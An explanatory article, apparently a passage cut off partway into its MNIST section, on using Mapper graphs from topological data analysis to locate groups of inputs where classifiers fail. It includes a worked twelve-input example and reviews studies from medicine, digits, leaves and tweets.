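# Finding a model's failure modes with Mapper graphs

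## Why average accuracy is not enough, and where Mapper came from

Mapper is an algorithm from topological data analysis, a branch of statistics that studies the shape of datasets. It takes a set of data points and a measure of how different any two are, and produces a graph. Each node in the graph is a cluster of similar points, and an edge joins two nodes that share at least one point. Early users applied these graphs to medical data to look for unusual groups of patients. Since 2018, researchers have also built them from the inputs of machine-learning models to find the kinds of input that a model often gets wrong.

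A single accuracy figure does not help with that search. Suppose a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, sorts photographs of road signs. It labels 950 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Forty of the photographs show signs at night with glare from a camera flash, and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong. It makes only 20 mistakes on the other 960. Its error rate is therefore 75% on signs with glare and about 2% on the rest, but its accuracy would still be 95% if the 50 mistakes were spread evenly over all the photographs.

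An obvious remedy is to read through the 50 mistakes. A reader would notice glare in 30 of them and might well blame the glare. The list doesn't support that conclusion, because it leaves out the photographs with glare that the classifier got right. If 600 of the 1,000 photographs had glare, and not 40, the same 30 mistakes would give an error rate of 30 in 600, or 5%, which is exactly the rate for the collection as a whole. Glare would then make no difference. Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

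$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{glare}) = \frac{P(\text{glare} \mid \text{error}) \, P(\text{error})}{P(\text{glare})}$$

The first term in the numerator, 0.6, comes from reading the mistakes, and the second, 0.05, comes from the overall accuracy. The denominator requires a count over all 1,000 photographs, including the ones the model got right. If the denominator is 0.04, the result is 0.75, and if it is 0.6, the result is 0.05.

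The count is easy once somebody has thought of glare and recorded it for every photograph, but often nobody has. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) describes this problem in medicine, where one class label can cover several visibly different conditions. For example, "lung cancer" includes solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. Performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not separate. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that failures in medical imaging often concentrate on technical, anatomical or demographic subsets, where a model has relied on a shortcut such as an image artefact found at only one site. It also reports that the metadata most readily available to developers do not always match these subsets.

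### Similar inputs, failure groups and failure modes

Finding such a subset without knowing what to look for requires a way to group similar inputs. Grouping starts with a dissimilarity, a number that is small when two inputs are alike and large when they are not. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works poorly because moving a sign slightly to the left changes many pixels. Researchers therefore often compare the numbers that the model computes from each photograph instead.

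A neural network turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers by which it represents that input internally. Purdue University's *The mind's eye of a neural network system* gives the example of a network that takes in 100,000 numbers and produces an embedding of 128, none of which corresponds to a physical feature that a person could name. From the embedding the network calculates a predicted class probability for every class, perhaps 0.7 for a stop sign, 0.2 for a no-entry sign and 0.1 for everything else, and its answer is normally the class with the highest probability. A common dissimilarity between two inputs is the ordinary straight-line distance between their embeddings $x$ and $y$:

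$$d(x, y) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2}$$

The next step is clustering, which divides data into groups so that items are more similar within a group than between groups. A clustering algorithm might put the 40 road sign photographs with glare together even though nobody had labeled the glare. A person could then count the right and wrong answers in that group and get 75%. This only works if the embeddings contain some information about the glare.

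A failure group is a set of similar inputs on which the measured error rate is raised. A failure mode is a way of failing that a person can describe and that recurs on new inputs. The 40 photographs are a failure group, while "the classifier misidentifies signs when a flash reflects off them" describes a failure mode, which somebody could test by taking another hundred pictures at night.

The distinction matters because chance also produces failure groups. Suppose a model errs on 5% of its inputs, entirely at random. A cluster of ten inputs then has about a 1.2% probability of containing three or more errors, an error rate of at least 30%. A graph with 300 such clusters will have, on average, three or four clusters with error rates that high. A group can also be real but hard to describe, if its members share something in the embedding that no person can see in the pictures.

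Published work does not always keep the two ideas apart. *Fibers of Failure* (Carlsson, Vejdemo-Johansson and colleagues, 2020) calls high-error groups "failure modes" as soon as it has picked them out of a Mapper graph. The paper looks for these groups because a model can fail in several different ways, and it argues that an improvement aimed at a global error measure often does worse than one that handles each type of error separately.

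### What other tools offer

The most familiar way to look at a large set of embeddings is to plot it in two dimensions with t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) or UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). These methods position the inputs so that close neighbours stay close where possible, and a person can then colour the scatter plot by error and search it by eye. Some distortion is unavoidable. In 128 dimensions, 129 points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane at most three can. A two-dimensional plot of those 129 points therefore has to put some pairs closer together than others, with no basis in the data. In practice, the plots can split a continuous group or push separate groups together, and the width of the gap between two clumps is a poor guide to how different they are.

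A Mapper graph also discards information, but in a different way. It records which data points belong to each node and which nodes are connected, while the positions of the nodes on the page have no meaning. Mapper can be combined with the other methods. *A Comprehensive Review of the Mapper Algorithm, a Topological Data Analysis Technique* (Madukpe, Ugoala and Zulkepli, 2025) lists several studies that used t-SNE or UMAP as the lens, the function whose values Mapper uses to slice the data before clustering. Any distortion from t-SNE or UMAP then affects the slices, but the clustering within each slice can still use the original distances.

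Saliency maps address a narrower problem. A saliency map highlights the pixels that most influenced one prediction about one image. It might show that the classifier responded to a bright patch on a particular stop sign, but it doesn't show how many other photographs have such a patch, or how often the classifier gets those right. Carlsson and colleagues make a similar complaint about SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that estimates how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. They point out that SHAP, which an earlier study had applied to a model of a steel furnace's electricity use, does not reveal the subsets of the data on which a model's predictions are far off.

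Slice discovery is any automatic search for coherent subsets of a dataset on which a model does badly. In medicine, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard approach divides the validation data by recorded attributes, which is essential for checking fairness but misses whatever the records leave out. Newer methods cluster the embeddings instead. The same paper objects that training pushes a deep network to ignore nuisance variables, such as small differences in how a machine acquired an image, so the embeddings may have lost the property that distinguishes the failures.

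That objection also applies to a Mapper graph built on embeddings, and changing how the groups are formed does not answer it. Mapper adds edges to ordinary clustering. A clustering algorithm typically returns a list of separate groups, while a Mapper graph also records which groups overlap, so a person can follow the edges out from a region of high error to see where the model starts to get things right. Experiments are needed to determine whether this finds failures that a plain list of clusters would miss.

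### From the shape of data to groups of patients

Topology is the mathematical study of properties that survive bending and stretching, such as the number of separate pieces or holes in an object. Michael Lesnick's *Studying the Shape of Data Using Topology*, published by the Institute for Advanced Study, names three features that topological data analysis looks for in a cloud of data points: clusters, loops and tendrils. Tendrils, which are long arms extending from a central core, matter most here because clustering alone can miss them. The arms all connect through the core, so a clustering algorithm may find just one group. Removing the core leaves each arm as a separate cluster.

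Singh, Mémoli and Carlsson (2007) introduced Mapper in *Topological Methods for the Analysis of High Dimensional Data Sets* as a form of "partial clustering". The algorithm cuts the data into overlapping slices according to the lens, clusters each slice separately, and joins clusters from different slices wherever they share points. Skycak, in *Intuiting the Mapper Algorithm*, illustrates this with body temperature as the lens. Two patients with a temperature of 101 degrees Fahrenheit land in the same slice, but if one has a bacterial infection and the other has flu, their blood tests can put them in different clusters.

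Singh and colleagues wanted Mapper to produce an image that was easy to understand and could point to areas of interest, rather than a fully accurate representation of the data. They also argued that small distances are usually more trustworthy than large ones, which often carry little meaning.

Singh and colleagues' medical example used a 1970s Stanford study of 145 people, some with diabetes, each described by six numbers such as age, relative weight and fasting blood glucose. Reaven and Miller had already examined these data with projection pursuit, a method that searches for the most revealing two- or three-dimensional view, and had seen a central core with two "flares". The flares corresponded to the adult-onset and juvenile-onset forms of the disease. Singh and colleagues ran Mapper with a lens that measured how densely the data lay around each patient, and coloured the nodes by the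 same quantity. The two flares reappeared as two arms ending in sparse nodes, with either three or four slices. Because the flares were already known, this was a check on the method. They hoped Mapper would detect such flares automatically in data where no two- or three-dimensional view showed them.

Four years later a study of breast cancer seemed to do just that. In *Topology based data analysis identifies a subgroup of breast cancers*, Nicolau, Levine and Carlsson (2011) started with 295 tumours from different patients, each described by the activity of 24,479 genes. They first reduced these to 262 dimensions, aiming to keep the structure relevant to cancer. The textbook chapter *Cancer Genomics* explains that the lens measured how far a tumour's gene activity deviated from that of normal breast tissue. The resulting graph had three tendrils. One tendril had a section far from normal tissue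 that contained 22 tumours (7.5% of the total) with high activity of the gene c-MYB. None of these 22 cancers had spread, and all the patients had survived.

Two features of this result made it a model for later work. First, Nicolau and colleagues formed the group without using any information about survival. They supplied only the distinction between tumour and healthy tissue, so the good outcomes were a separate finding about a group identified from gene activity alone. Colouring a graph of similar inputs by a model's error rate follows the same logic, provided that the errors were not used to build the graph. Second, the older methods had not isolated these patients. The standard scheme sorts breast cancers into five groups, and the 22 tumours were scattered over three of them. Hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by repeatedly merging the closest ones, also split them. Nicolau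 and colleagues called the group "invisible to cluster methods", but a comparison with a few clustering procedures cannot establish such a strong claim.

Still, 22 patients from one dataset are a small basis for claiming a new type of cancer. *Cancer Genomics* reports a check on 960 other breast tumours, which used two genes that were highly active in the original group instead of a second graph. Both genes were more than twice as active as usual in 32 of these tumours, and those patients also had excellent survival. This tests the group's description on new cases, and a group of model failures would need the same kind of test before it could be called a failure mode. The match is loose, though, because 32 in 960 is 3.3%, less than half the original share, and two genes only roughly approximate a position in a graph.

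A 2025 study, *A novel method for subgroup discovery in precision medicine*, went further and looked for the group itself in new data. It used an automatic search for a lens that would produce a "hotspot", here a cluster of patients with a poor prognosis. Among 1,429 patients with oestrogen-receptor-positive breast cancer, the search selected a weighted combination of 222 genes. No hotspot appeared when UMAP or any of three other standard dimension-reduction methods served as the lens. The search used survival to choose among graphs, so the hotspot's poor survival in these patients was partly a result of that choice. Better evidence is that the same lens produced a similar hotspot in an independent set of patients.

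By then, Mapper had spread well beyond medicine. Madukpe and colleagues reviewed 89 articles and found little activity before 2017 and a peak in 2024, with uses in finance, environmental science, neuroimaging and machine learning. Fibers of Failure extended Mapper from patients to a model's errors, with a first version in 2018 and the full article in 2020. Gunnar Carlsson, who co-wrote the 2007 and 2011 papers, co-wrote that article too. A Purdue group followed in 2023 with a variant for neural network predictions, and in 2025 the company BluelightAI applied Mapper to questions that a language model answers wrongly.

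## How the graph is built and coloured

Mapper starts from a set of inputs $X$ and a dissimilarity $d$. The user then chooses a lens $f$, a clustering algorithm and a cover, which is a set of overlapping intervals of lens values. Singh and colleagues placed no conditions on the clustering algorithm. They required only a dissimilarity for every pair of inputs, so the inputs can be images, patients or sentences.

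### The construction

Suppose the lens values run from $a$ to $b$. The user covers this range with $n$ intervals of equal length $\ell$, each of which shares a fraction $k$ of its length with the next. The number $n$ is the resolution and $k$ is the overlap. Laid end to end, the intervals would stretch over $n\ell$, and the $n-1$ overlaps shorten this by $k\ell$ each, so

$$n\ell - (n-1)k\ell = b - a, \qquad \ell = \frac{b-a}{n-(n-1)k}$$

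*Hotspot identification for Mapper graphs* (Loughrey, Orr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lens that runs from 0 to 1, with four intervals and an overlap of 20%. Each interval then has length 5/17, or about 0.29.

Each interval $I_s$ picks out a slice of the data, which contains the inputs whose lens values fall inside it:

$$X_s = \{z \in X : f(z) \in I_s\}$$

An input whose lens value lies in an overlap belongs to two slices. Mapper runs the clustering algorithm on each slice separately, using the dissimilarity and not the lens. Every cluster becomes a node, and an edge joins two nodes $v$ and $w$ if they share an input ($v \cap w \neq \varnothing$). Clusters from the same slice share no inputs, so every edge joins clusters from two overlapping slices, and without overlap the graph would have no edges.

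Colouring comes last and does not alter the graph. Let $\text{err}(z)$ be 1 if the model gets input $z$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The colour of a node then represents its error rate, the average over the inputs it contains:

$$e(v) = \frac{1}{|v|}\sum_{z \in v} \text{err}(z)$$

The same formula works for any other quantity, such as patients' survival. Singh and colleagues also sized each node by its number of inputs. This helps when searching for errors, because a 100% error rate means much less over three inputs than over 300.

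### Twelve inputs by hand

Suppose a model sorts inputs into two classes, and we test it on twelve inputs. Each input has one measured feature, $x$, and a probability $p$ that the model assigned to its true class. Because there are only two classes, the model is wrong whenever $p$ is below 0.5. The table lists the inputs in order of $x$.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | L | K | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
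| $x$ | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| $p$ | .10 | .20 | .35 | .52 | .65 | .90 | .80 | .95 | .15 | .25 | .38 | .55 |
| Result | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

The lens here is $p$, and the dissimilarity is the difference in $x$. Three intervals with an overlap of 25% have length $1/(3 - 0.5) = 0.4$, so they are [0, 0.4], [0.3, 0.7] and [0.6, 1]. The lowest slice contains A, B, C, G, H and I, the middle slice contains C, D, E, I and J, and the highest slice contains E, F, K and L.

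The clustering algorithm is single linkage with a cutoff of 1.0. It places two inputs in the same cluster if a chain of inputs in the slice connects them in steps of at most 1.0. In the lowest slice, A, B and C lie within 0.5 of one another, and so do G, H and I, but C and G are 4.5 apart, so the slice splits into two clusters. The middle slice splits at the same place, and the highest slice forms a single cluster.

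| Node | Slice | Errors | Error rate | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | lowest | 3 of 3 | 100% | CDE, through C |
| GHI | lowest | 3 of 3 | 100% | IJ, through I |
| CDE | middle | 1 of 3 | 33% | ABC, through C; EFKL, through E |
| IJ | middle | 1 of 2 | 50% | GHI, through I |
| EFKL | highest | 0 of 4 | 0% | CDE, through E |

The graph has five nodes, three edges and two connected components, which are pieces with no edge between them. Two separate nodes contain only errors, one at low $x$ and one at high $x$. Along the path from ABC through CDE to EFKL, the errors disappear as $x$ rises from 1.0 to 3.0. The path from GHI ends at IJ because the model is not confidently right about any input with a high $x$.

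The result depends on the cutoff. At a cutoff of 5.0, single linkage joins points across the gap of 4.5, so A, B, C, G, H and I become one node. The middle slice also becomes one node, and the graph shrinks to a chain of three nodes with error rates of 100%, 40% and 0%. Someone reading that graph would see one failure group instead of two, and would struggle to describe it because its members have $x$ near 1 or near 6, with none in between.

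Small differences in the cover matter too. Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson (2018), in *Fibres of Failure*, define the overlap differently from Loughrey and colleagues. They cut the range into $n$ equal parts of length $\Delta$ and widen each part by a fraction $q/2$ of $\Delta$ on either side, without going past the ends of the range:

$$I_s = \left[a + \left(s - 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}\right)\Delta,\; a + \left(s + \tfrac{q}{2}\right)\Delta\right]$$

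With three parts and $q = 0.2$, the middle interval is again [0.3, 0.7], but the lowest now ends at 0.367. Input I, with $p = 0.38$, drops out of the lowest slice, and GHI shrinks to GH. GH is then no longer connected to IJ, so the graph has three components. A stated overlap is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

Because of the overlap, some inputs also count twice. The five nodes have 15 members but only 12 distinct inputs. Eight of the 15 members are errors, or 53%, while the model's actual error rate is 50%. Pooling the inputs from a region's nodes and counting each one once gives the region's error rate. For example, ABC and CDE together contain five inputs with three errors, or 60%, while the average of their two colours is 67%.

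### Choosing how to cluster

Real data rarely have a gap as obvious as the one between C and G. Singh and colleagues set the cutoff from the distances at which single linkage joins clusters. In the lowest slice of the example, these are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 4.5. They draw a histogram of the distances and stop joining at the first empty stretch, which here begins just above 0.3. They warned that this rule tends to find only the dense clusters when densities differ, and that it can get some arrangements wrong. When they applied Mapper to three-dimensional shapes, they computed a cutoff for each slice and used the median for all of them.

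Another option is to fix the number of clusters in advance, as Loughrey and colleagues did with breast cancer data, using three clusters in every slice. This can create artificial splits. With two clusters per slice in the twelve-input example, the highest slice would split at its widest gap, between F and L, although that gap is only 0.4.

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2025), in *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains*, saw splits of this kind inside uniform regions and chose HDBSCAN, an algorithm that infers the number of clusters from how densely the points lie. HDBSCAN also treats points that fit no cluster as noise and leaves them out of the graph. This is a drawback when searching for failures, because the omitted points may include rare inputs that the model gets wrong. Their error rate is worth computing separately.

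Wang (2019), in *Topological Data Analysis for Data Scientists*, explains that more intervals produce finer detail and more clusters with fewer points in each, while more overlap produces more connections. Wang lists how to choose the lens, clustering algorithm, intervals and colour as an unsolved problem. Rair and colleagues chose 40 intervals and 30% overlap after looking at graphs made with various settings. More than 50 intervals left many disconnected nodes, and fewer than 30 hid the finer connections.

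Mapper approximates the Reeb graph, which is defined for a continuous shape with a continuous function on it. For each value of the function, the Reeb graph shrinks every connected piece of the shape at that value to a single point, and it records how the pieces merge and split as the value changes. Mapper works from a finite sample, using intervals in place of single values and clusters in place of connected pieces. Carlsson and colleagues note that the graph reflects the shape of the data if the lens and cover suit the data well enough. Saul and Arendt (2018) point out in *Machine Learning Explanations* that, in practice, there is little guarantee that a cover meets the required conditions.

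### What counts as similar

The dissimilarity measure determines which failures can appear as a group. If inputs that fail for the same reason are far apart under this measure, Mapper spreads them over many nodes, whichever lens is used.

Raw pixels can be enough for small, centred images, such as handwritten digits on a grid of 8 by 8. For embeddings, a common alternative to the straight-line distance is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ and ignores their lengths:

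$$d(u, v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The choice of layer matters because each layer of a network has its own embedding, and the last layers mostly encode the answer the model is about to give. Rair and colleagues studied RoBERTa-Large, a language model that they had trained further to detect offensive tweets. Their dataset had 10,753 tweets, each judged by five people, and the majority vote served as the true label. They built Mapper graphs from the model's final embeddings, which have 1,024 numbers each, and coloured the same graphs first by the predicted label and then by the true one. In more than 98% of the connected components, at least 90% of the tweets had the same predicted label. Agreement with the true labels was lower for tweets on which the five people had disagreed.

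Failures can therefore be hard to find in the final layer, where an inoffensive tweet that the model classifies as offensive tends to lie among tweets that really are offensive. The model classifies most of those neighbours correctly, so the node's error rate may look unremarkable. An embedding from an earlier layer may keep more of what the misclassified tweets have in common. The double colouring also helps, because a component with a uniform prediction and mixed true labels must contain errors.

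In their experiment on handwritten digits, Carlsson and colleagues used activations, the numbers that individual units in a network produce, from several layers. They left out the final ten activations, which are the probabilities of the ten digits. Including them would have made the similarity between images depend on the model's errors.

Recorded variables are a further possibility. These might be a patient's age and the model of scanner, or, in Carlsson and colleagues' study of a steel furnace, 48 measurements describing each batch of steel. Such variables come in different units, and without scaling, a weight in kilograms would swamp a proportion between 0 and 1. The usual remedy divides each difference by a measure of spread $s_i$ for that variable:

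$$d(u, v) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(\frac{u_i - v_i}{s_i}\right)^2}$$

Carlsson and colleagues used the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values, for the furnace. A group formed from recorded variables is easier to describe because the variables already have names, but it can't capture a cause that nobody measured. Embeddings can capture such a cause, though the resulting groups are harder to describe. A person who finds a group with one kind of dissimilarity can therefore check it against the other, for instance by looking up the scanner model for every X-ray in a group found through embeddings.

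### Error as a lens and error as a colour

If the lens values of two inputs differ by more than the length of an interval, no slice contains both inputs, so the clustering cannot put them in the same node. Carlsson and colleagues call this "enforced separation". In the twelve-input example with $p$ as the lens, A ($p = 0.10$) and E ($p = 0.65$) can never share a node, however similar they are in $x$, because their values of $p$ differ by more than 0.4.

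Fibers of Failure relies on this property by using a measure of prediction error as one of the lenses. This keeps badly wrong predictions apart from good ones and lets the clustering sort the bad ones by similarity. The lens limits how much $p$ can vary within a single node, but a node from the middle slice, such as CDE, can still mix right and wrong answers. A group of several nodes can vary far more, as the chain from ABC to EFKL shows. The 2018 version of the paper therefore overstates the result when it says that this method "guarantees" uniform error in any group extracted from the graph.

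Using error as a lens produces high-error nodes whether or not the errors are related to similarity. For example, suppose the twelve values of $x$ stay the same but the probabilities alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 in order of $x$. The model now gets A, C, E, L, G and I wrong and the other six right, and no range of $x$ is harder than another. With $p$ as the lens and a cutoff of 1.0, the lowest slice still splits into two nodes, ACEL and GI, both with an error rate of 100%. These nodes look just like the two failure groups in the original example.

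We now take $x$ as the lens and use the errors only for colouring. Four intervals of length 1.8, starting at 1.0, 2.5, 4.0 and 5.5, produce three nodes because one is empty.

| Node | Error rate, original probabilities | Error rate, alternating probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ABCDEFL | 3 of 7 (43%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| LK | 0 of 2 (0%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| GHIJ | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

With alternating probabilities, every node has an error rate close to the overall 50%, which correctly suggests that $x$ does not matter. With the original probabilities, the errors concentrate in GHIJ, although the errors were not used to form that node. Its high error rate is therefore a finding about the inputs, just as survival was a finding about the 22 breast cancers. But this graph misses that A, B and C are all errors, because they share a node with four inputs that the model gets right, and that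 node's error rate of 43% is below the average. A finer cover could separate them, but the nodes would be smaller and their error rates noisier.

Using error as a lens is therefore better for isolating candidate groups, but using it as a colour gives stronger evidence that a group is unusual. To make up for part of the lens's weakness, a person who finds a group can go back to the full dataset and count every similar input, including the ones the model got right. In the original data, A, B and C are the only inputs with $x$ between 1.0 and 1.5, so the error rate there is 100%. In the alternating data, the range of $x$ covered by ACEL also contains B, D and F, which the model gets right, so the error rate falls to 4 in 7. The list of mistaken road signs was misleading because it also left out the inputs the model got right.

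Many lenses are unrelated to error. In the studies that Madukpe and colleagues list, the most common lens is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Others measure how densely the data lie around a point, or how far a point is from the rest. Users can also combine lenses, which turns the intervals into boxes. Fibers of Failure used up to four lenses at once, including error.

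Building the graph from a model's predictions is a compromise, since predictions are closely related to the model's errors but do not depend on the true labels. *Deep Graph Mapper* (2020) applies Mapper to networks, such as users connected to one another, with a classifier's output as the lens and the true labels as the colour. In a network of spammers and ordinary users, mistakes appear as nodes at the spam end of the lens with the colour of ordinary users. GTDA, the variant described in *Topological structure of complex predictions* (2022), also builds the graph from a model's predictions, and it can mark estimated errors on the graph without true labels.

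### Picking groups out of the graph

On a small graph, a person can pick out failure groups by eye. In 2018 Carlsson and colleagues recommended looking for flares and for tightly connected regions that are only loosely linked to their surroundings. The 2020 article adds that the error within a group should be as close to constant as possible. Choosing by eye is slow on a graph with hundreds of nodes, and two people may draw the boundaries differently.

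Community detection automates the choice. It divides a graph into groups of nodes with many edges inside each group and few between them. A common measure of success is modularity, which compares the share of edges inside the groups with the share expected if the edges were placed at random. For a graph with $m$ edges,

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{D_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L_c$ is the number of edges inside group $c$ and $D_c$ is the total number of edge ends at its nodes. On the five-node graph from the twelve-input example, modularity is highest, at 0.44, when each connected component forms one group. Splitting ABC off from CDE and EFKL lowers it to 0.28. Modularity alone would therefore put the node with 100% errors and the node with none in the same group, because it takes no account of colour.

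Carlsson and colleagues weight each edge by how similar the average errors of its two nodes are, with stronger edges between more similar nodes. They then use hierarchical clustering to turn the weighted graph into a tree of possible groupings, from many small groups to a few large ones, and use modularity to select one. The procedure is part of commercial software from the company Ayasdi, which has patented it, so other researchers may have trouble reproducing the exact groups.

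Loughrey and colleagues published a simpler method that anyone can follow by hand. They define a hotspot as a set of nodes that meets four conditions:

- The nodes are connected to one another.
- Their averages differ by no more than a threshold $\tau$.
- The group's average differs from that of its neighbourhood by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$.
- The group is large enough not to be an outlier, but smaller than its neighbourhood.

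To find candidate hotspots, the method weights each edge by the difference between the averages of its two nodes. In the five-node graph, the weights are 0.67 for ABC–CDE, 0.50 for GHI–IJ and 0.33 for CDE–EFKL. With $\tau = 0.4$, only CDE and EFKL merge. ABC then has an average of 1, and its neighbourhood, CDE and EFKL together, has an average of 0.17. ABC is a hotspot because the difference of 0.83 exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon = 0.4$ and ABC is smaller than its neighbourhood.

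GHI does not qualify, even though every input in it is an error. Its only neighbour, IJ, has two inputs to GHI's three, so GHI fails the condition on size. (The step-by-step version of the algorithm tests only how much the sizes differ, and GHI could pass that test.) A component with no error-free surroundings would be even harder to classify, because the method works by contrasting a group with its neighbours. Anyone using it to look for failures should inspect small, isolated components separately.

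Loughrey and colleagues tested the method on three artificial graphs with known hotspots and found all of them, with no false alarms. The number of hotspots was sensitive to the minimum size, and a low setting produced many very small ones. They also note that if the averages climb steadily from node to node, many different stretches satisfy the condition on $\tau$, and the algorithm picks one arbitrarily. The edge of a failure group may then depend more on the algorithm's choice than on the model's behaviour.

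An input can also belong to two nodes that end up in different groups. In a study of bank customers, *Topological Data Analysis for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Customer Segmentation* (2025) forms communities around density peaks in the Mapper graph and assigns each customer to the community that contains most of that customer's nodes. The same rule would stop a model's error from being counted in two failure groups.

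### Digits and leaves

*Confusion Analysis using Mapper Algorithm*, a tutorial for the Python library tda-mapper, shows the whole process on images of handwritten digits. Each image is a grid of 8 by 8 pixels, and therefore a list of 64 numbers. The lens is the first two principal components. The tutorial covers each component's range with ten intervals that overlap by 50%, which gives 100 overlapping boxes, and the clustering algorithm looks for ten clusters in each box. The text describes this clustering as taking place in the two-dimensional space, but the code passes the algorithm all 64 pixel values. The graph has 381 nodes and 736 edges.

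The tutorial colours the nodes twice. One colouring shows the most common digit in each node. When digits tie, the code takes their average, so a node with equal numbers of 3s and 9s gets the colour for 6. The other colouring shows entropy, a measure of how mixed the labels are. If a fraction $q_i$ of the images in a node show the digit $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

A node with only one digit has an entropy of 0, and a node split evenly between two digits has an entropy of 1. Most nodes in the graph have low entropy. The tutorial lists the five nodes with the highest entropy and shows the images in the top one. These images look distorted and show several different digits.

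The tutorial presents this as a way to find images that are hard to classify, but it never trains a classifier, so the colours do not represent errors. A node has mixed labels when images of different digits are close in pixel distance, but a good classifier might still tell them apart. A classifier might also read every 1 with a long upper stroke as a 7, and a node containing only such 1s would then have an entropy of 0 and an error rate of 100%. To search for failure groups with the same graph, a user would need to run a model on the images and colour each node by the share of its images that the model gets wrong.

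Saul and Arendt started from a trained classifier that sorted leaves into ten species using 14 measurements, such as elongation and smoothness. It was right on 91.5% of the test leaves. They wanted to use all ten predicted probabilities as lenses, but dividing each into ten intervals would have made $10^{10}$ boxes, so they used sets defined by rank instead. One set contains the leaves for which chestnut is the most likely species, another those for which it is the second most likely, and so on, provided that the probability is above one tenth. A leaf with several plausible species belongs to several sets, and these shared leaves create the graph's edges.

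They coloured each node by its most common species and used the graph to examine one chestnut leaf, which the classifier had identified correctly but with low confidence. The two nodes that contained it held no other chestnuts, and the leaves around it included primrose and spindle. They then traced "escape routes", the shortest paths from the leaf's node to regions without any chestnuts, to see how leaf shapes changed along them. They also applied Mapper to a clothing-image classifier with 84.8% accuracy and found that the regions for shirts, T-shirts and pullovers merged.

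These graphs show which classes a model treats as similar, but they do not show how often the model is wrong in any region, because the colour represents species or type of clothing. Saul and Arendt also kept only the largest connected component of each graph. For the leaves, every discarded component was a single node. In a search for failures, the same step could discard many of the errors. In the twelve-input example, it would remove GHI and with it half of the model's errors.

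## Noisy handwritten digits, with prediction error as a lens

After picking out regions of high error from the Mapper graph, a user of Fibers of Failure (FiFa) can use them to correct the model's predictions or to work out what went wrong. Carlsson and colleagues demonstrated both uses on handwritten digits, in an experiment that appears in both the preprint and the article. Digits are a convenient test case because anyone can look at a misread 5 and judge whether an explanation makes sense.

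### A network that had never seen noise

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Carlsson and colleagues used 60,000 clean images to train a small convolutional neural network, a type of network whose first layers respond to local patterns such as strokes and corners. They chose its design arbitrarily, requiring only that it perform well on clean digits. It classified 99.05% of the 10,000 test images correctly.

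To produce failures, they flipped a random 25% of the pixels in every test image, or 196 out of 784. Accuracy fell to 40.45%, while guessing would give about 10%. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) had published the noise procedure as one of 15 ways to corrupt the digits, but with a much milder setting. Mu and Gilmer's network, also trained on clean digits, still classified 95.20% of the images with this milder noise correctly.

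The main cause of the failures was therefore known in advance. The network misread 5,955 noisy images and only 95 clean ones, so noisy images account for about 98% of the errors. The graph could add to this by separating the errors into different kinds.

### Building the graphs

Carlsson and colleagues pooled and shuffled the clean and noisy versions of the test digits, 20,000 images in all. They built five Mapper graphs, each from a different selection of 16,000 images, and kept the remaining 4,000 for testing each time.

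To compare two images, they used 9,472 activations from the network, taken from the end of its convolutional part up to just before the final layer. They measured dissimilarity with the variance-normalised Euclidean distance, the same scaled distance as for recorded variables. It scales each activation by its standard deviation, so every activation has the same weight on average. However, one layer supplies 9,216 of the activations and two layers closer to the output supply 128 each, so the large layer contributes about 97% of the average squared distance. Whether two images count as similar therefore depends mainly on the patterns they produce at the end of the convolutional part, and much less on whether the network is close to giving the same answer for both. Neither version of the paper mentions this imbalance.

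There were four lenses:

- the first principal component
- the probability that the network gave to the digit it predicted
- the probability that it gave to the true digit
- the true digit itself

The probability the network gives the true digit is the measure of error. Adding the probability of the predicted digit as a second lens separates confident mistakes from narrow ones. If the network correctly reads a 5 with a probability of 0.9, both lenses have the value 0.9. If it reads the 5 as an 8 with a probability of 0.9, the value is 0.9 for the predicted digit and at most 0.1 for the true digit. In a narrow mistake, these values might be 0.45 and 0.40.

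These lenses require true labels, but Carrière and Michel (2019), in *Statistical analysis of Mapper for stochastic and multivariate filters*, used only a classifier's estimated probabilities for three classes. Their graph was shaped like a triangle, with confident predictions at the corners, points whose probability was split mainly between two classes along the sides, and the most uncertain points in the middle. Such a graph shows where a classifier is uncertain, but it would not expose a 5 that the network confidently classifies as an 8, because that image would appear in the corner with the real 8s.

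Carlsson and colleagues included the true digit as a lens so that each failure group would contain images of only one digit, as the correction described later requires. This works only if no interval of that lens contains two digits. For example, ten intervals over the range from 0 to 9 each have a length of 0.9 before widening. Under the paper's definition of overlap, the first interval extends to $0.9(1 + q/2)$, so it includes both 0 and 1 once $q$ exceeds about 0.22. Twenty intervals would avoid the problem at any permitted overlap. The paper gives neither the number of intervals nor the overlap, so readers can't check this condition or easily reproduce the graphs.

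Separating the digits has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. Suppose noise makes 3s, 5s and 9s look like 8s by filling the same kind of gap. A person would probably call this one failure mode, but the graph must split it into at least three groups, because no node contains two different digits and no edge joins nodes with different digits.

### About forty groups per graph

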